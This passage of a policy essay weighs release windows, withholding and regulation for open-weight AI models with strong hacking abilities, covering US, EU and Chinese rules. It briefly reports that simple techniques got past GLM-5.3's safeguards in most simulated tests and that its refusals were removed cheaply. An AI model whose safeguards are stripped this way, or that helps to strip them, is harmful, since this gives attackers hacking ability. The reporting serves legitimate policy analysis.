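Suppose defenders take six months on average, so μ is 2, and λ is 0.95. The first part is 2/2.95, or 68%. For a two-week window, the second part is 11% and the head start is about 7%. For a six-month window, the second part is 77% and the head start is about 52%. The table compares these results with those for Commey's own deployment rate of 2.5 and for much slower defenders.

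| Length of window | Defenders take 6 months on average (μ = 2) | 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 2 years (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 35% | 42% | 10% |
| Six months | 52% | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 64% | 70% | 26% |
| Weights never published | 68% | 72% | 34% |

Z.ai's two-week window was therefore too short to protect much, unless its partners could install fixes unusually fast. The formula may overstate the protection from short windows, because it allows some defenders to finish almost at once. In practice, defenders usually have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, which rarely takes only a few days.

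Each extension of a window helps less than the last. With μ at 2, doubling a six-month window to a year raises the chance of a head start from 52% to 64%. Doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 74%. A developer should therefore spend money on repairs as well as on early access. Commey also recommends tying the publication date to results, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than setting it in advance.

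The restriction on Mythos Preview provides a rough check. It began about 4.7 months before an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If repairs took six months on average, defenders would have finished about 54% of them by then. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws were repaired and how many users installed the repairs.

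### Where the welfare model falls short

Commey chose the rates for illustration and states that no existing data can supply them. The measured lag between closed and open models is based on when a file appeared, not when a particular group could use it, so it can't substitute for λ. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights and still be unable to use them.

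A more serious problem is that Commey treats the groups' searches for a substitute as independent, although one open release can give all three groups a substitute on the same day. If an equally capable open model is certain to appear in seven months, publishing the first model today adds to people's abilities only until then and has no effect at the one-year mark. The assumption that casual misusers never find a substitute therefore exaggerates the lasting harm of a single release when other developers are close behind. The assumption is more realistic after a large jump in capability, or if all the leading developers withhold their models.

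The welfare model also treats access as all or nothing, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits and not at long attacks. It assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model or loses control of it, yet unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview within weeks. Such a breach would shorten the window in practice.

The welfare model is still useful for exposing gaps in an argument. Someone who claims that a delay gives defenders time should be able to name the people it delays, estimate how long they would wait without the release, and list the repairs that defenders will finish by then. Commey suggests reopening the decision whenever a rival publishes new weights, running costs fall sharply or defenders miss their targets.

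### Toner's case for using the delay

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. It distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the enormous computing clusters that frontier models need. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year until it runs on ordinary equipment.

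She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a related argument that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, whereas copied weights have no equivalent.

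Toner therefore treats the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", or preparation window. For hacking, governments could help the operators of power and water systems rework their security and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they could screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, not expert advice. Most of these measures would help regardless of which AI model an attacker used.

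She supports some delay because it lengthens the buffer, but she rejects the hope of containing a capability indefinitely. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, since defenders can start preparing as soon as they know what is coming.

Toner also describes how her approach could fail. AI may advance so quickly that several threats arrive together, or the repairs may be too hard. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai's jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, made without a new base model, came close to that.

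The programmer at jyn.dev has made more specific proposals for defending against hacking. Governments would fund the staff who sort and install fixes, set repair deadlines according to risk, and start with hospitals and local authorities, which have few other sources of money. These proposals address how quickly fixes are deployed, which is the most important part of the formula.

### The case for withholding dangerous models

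Toner wrote in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to stop malicious actors from ever getting AI that could cause a catastrophe. By her account, they would do this by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards. She accepts most of their premises, including that enough people would attempt a massively harmful attack, that society can't reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions.

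These premises make a strong case for withholding some models. If one attack could be that bad, each year before the capability becomes widely available is very valuable, and publishing a model too early can't be undone. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web reports that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

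Withholding a model keeps its capability from spreading only if every developer able to build a similar model does the same. If there are five such developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding, the chance that all five will is only 59%. A developer that delays its own model after a jump in capability may hold back the spread by several months, but other developers' releases are outside its control.

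The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many supporters of "nonproliferation", when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own view. Biology is harder for both sides. Four to seven months may be enough to repair important software, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so the case for withholding a model is much stronger when the risk is biological.

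### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The July 2026 letter against bans was first signed by more than 70 companies. A later version that Microsoft hosts, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists well over 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories cite the usual benefits of privacy, low cost and independence from any one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

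The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, though for open weights it could mean waiting until the harm has happened and the remedy no longer works.

Another argument against closing down American open models, published in Just Security, is that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models anyway, so they would turn to Chinese ones. This is convincing for ordinary models, but it doesn't by itself justify releasing one that tests have shown to be dangerous.

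In its July statement, Anthropic denied ever calling for a ban on open-weight models. Dario Amodei objects to a ban mainly on practical grounds, arguing that it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to build a weapon, and would protect US AI companies from competition. He proposes tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt.

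Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He expects it to favour attackers in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He would settle such questions by testing. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that could make open-weight models safer.

By September, Anthropic was describing a danger that already existed. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They judged that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Z.ai draws the opposite lesson from Mythos. It argues, according to Baptista and Chen,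 that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools, not just a limited number of closed developers.

Both camps have money at stake. As Commey points out, a company that sells hosted access profits from withholding even if the delay protects nobody, and a company that profits from open release may not pay for the resulting misuse. Their positions still overlap. OpenAI signed the letter against bans but has also called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

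The letter's strongest point is that defenders sometimes need a model no provider can switch off. Commey suggests that important organisations could meet this need by keeping a vetted model on their own machines, without anyone publishing it.

### What US rules cover

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to cooperate with a review. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval.

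On August 4 the White House told leading companies how the reviews would work. The reviews exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. The framework may stay secret, so these details come from people familiar with it.

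Closed developers may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes officials deciding which companies could use the newest models and asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. In June the government had already used export law to cut off access to Fable 5. It can't cut off access to a model that people have downloaded.

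The US is not known to have banned Chinese open models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, despite the sanctions threat after Kimi K3. Zhou describes a narrower response of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. A month later, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported that policymakers had discussed restrictions and that Chinese developers still feared them.

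A ban could stop American companies from hosting a model or building it into products. This would make casual use harder, but it would also take the model away from American defenders. The weights would soon reappear on file-sharing sites, as the programmer at jyn.dev predicts. Another developer would eventually publish an equally capable model.

Controls on computing power apply earlier in the process. A rule issued in November and due to take effect on the 19th covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Singh cites an estimate that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

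The rule might therefore slow the training of the next Kimi or GLM model. It does little about the current ones, because Kimi K3 can run on a group of 64 chips, far below the limit. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

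### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding on any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including a foreign company that publishes weights. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that use a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork that others must give regulators and customers.

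The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, but it makes some of them difficult to carry out. For example, the developer can't monitor incidents on machines it doesn't know about.

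Training computation is an imperfect guide to danger. A common estimate of it is six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, but it has to notice the model first. As training methods improve, more capable models could fall below the threshold.

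Since August 2026 the Act has let the Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order could remove official downloads and discourage European companies from using the model, but copies on private machines would remain.

People who alter a model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally count as a new developer only if the change uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for $4,400, a change far below that threshold. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warned just before the duties for general-purpose models began that existing governance was not equipped for open models whose safeguards users can bypass.

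### China's support for open models

China encourages open release. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, The Next Web reports. A 2025 government plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries, according to Commey. A July 2026 conference statement endorsed international open-source work as long as it is responsible.

Chinese law regulates AI services more strictly than model files. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must follow rules on content, data and privacy, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. These rules do not cover research or internal use. According to The Next Web, Stanford researcher Graham Webster notes that the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. They also give the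 government no power over copies of a model abroad.

Some Chinese developers have begun to add precautions. Baptista and Chen quote the view that Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows open-weight risk management in China "becoming more sophisticated". Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because an outbreak would threaten it too. If China did not take part, mandatory tests would not cover the developers of the strongest open models.

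The table summarises what each set of rules can do before and after publication.

| Rules | Before publication | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary reviews | Can give the government early access to closed models | Nothing, since open models are outside them |
| US controls on chips and remote computing | Can slow the training of later models | Little effect on running an existing one |
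| A US ban on Chinese open models, if adopted | Could discourage release by threatening US business | Could stop lawful hosting and use in the US |
| EU AI Act | Requires tests and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | Can end official distribution in Europe and impose fines |
| Chinese rules on AI services | Require checks for certain public services | Cover services in China, but not copies abroad |
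| Licence terms | None | Can bind companies that a developer can find and sue |

Developers write the licences for their own models. According to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and GLM-5.3's requires a security review for the very largest companies. Courts have not tested many of these terms, and criminals have no reason to follow them.

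None of these rules required Z.ai to submit GLM-5.3 to a US safety test before releasing it. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due to come out. The mandatory testing that Anthropic and OpenAI want would require American developers to have their models tested before release. The US government could enforce that requirement on a Chinese developer only by restricting chips, imposing sanctions or limiting access to the American market.
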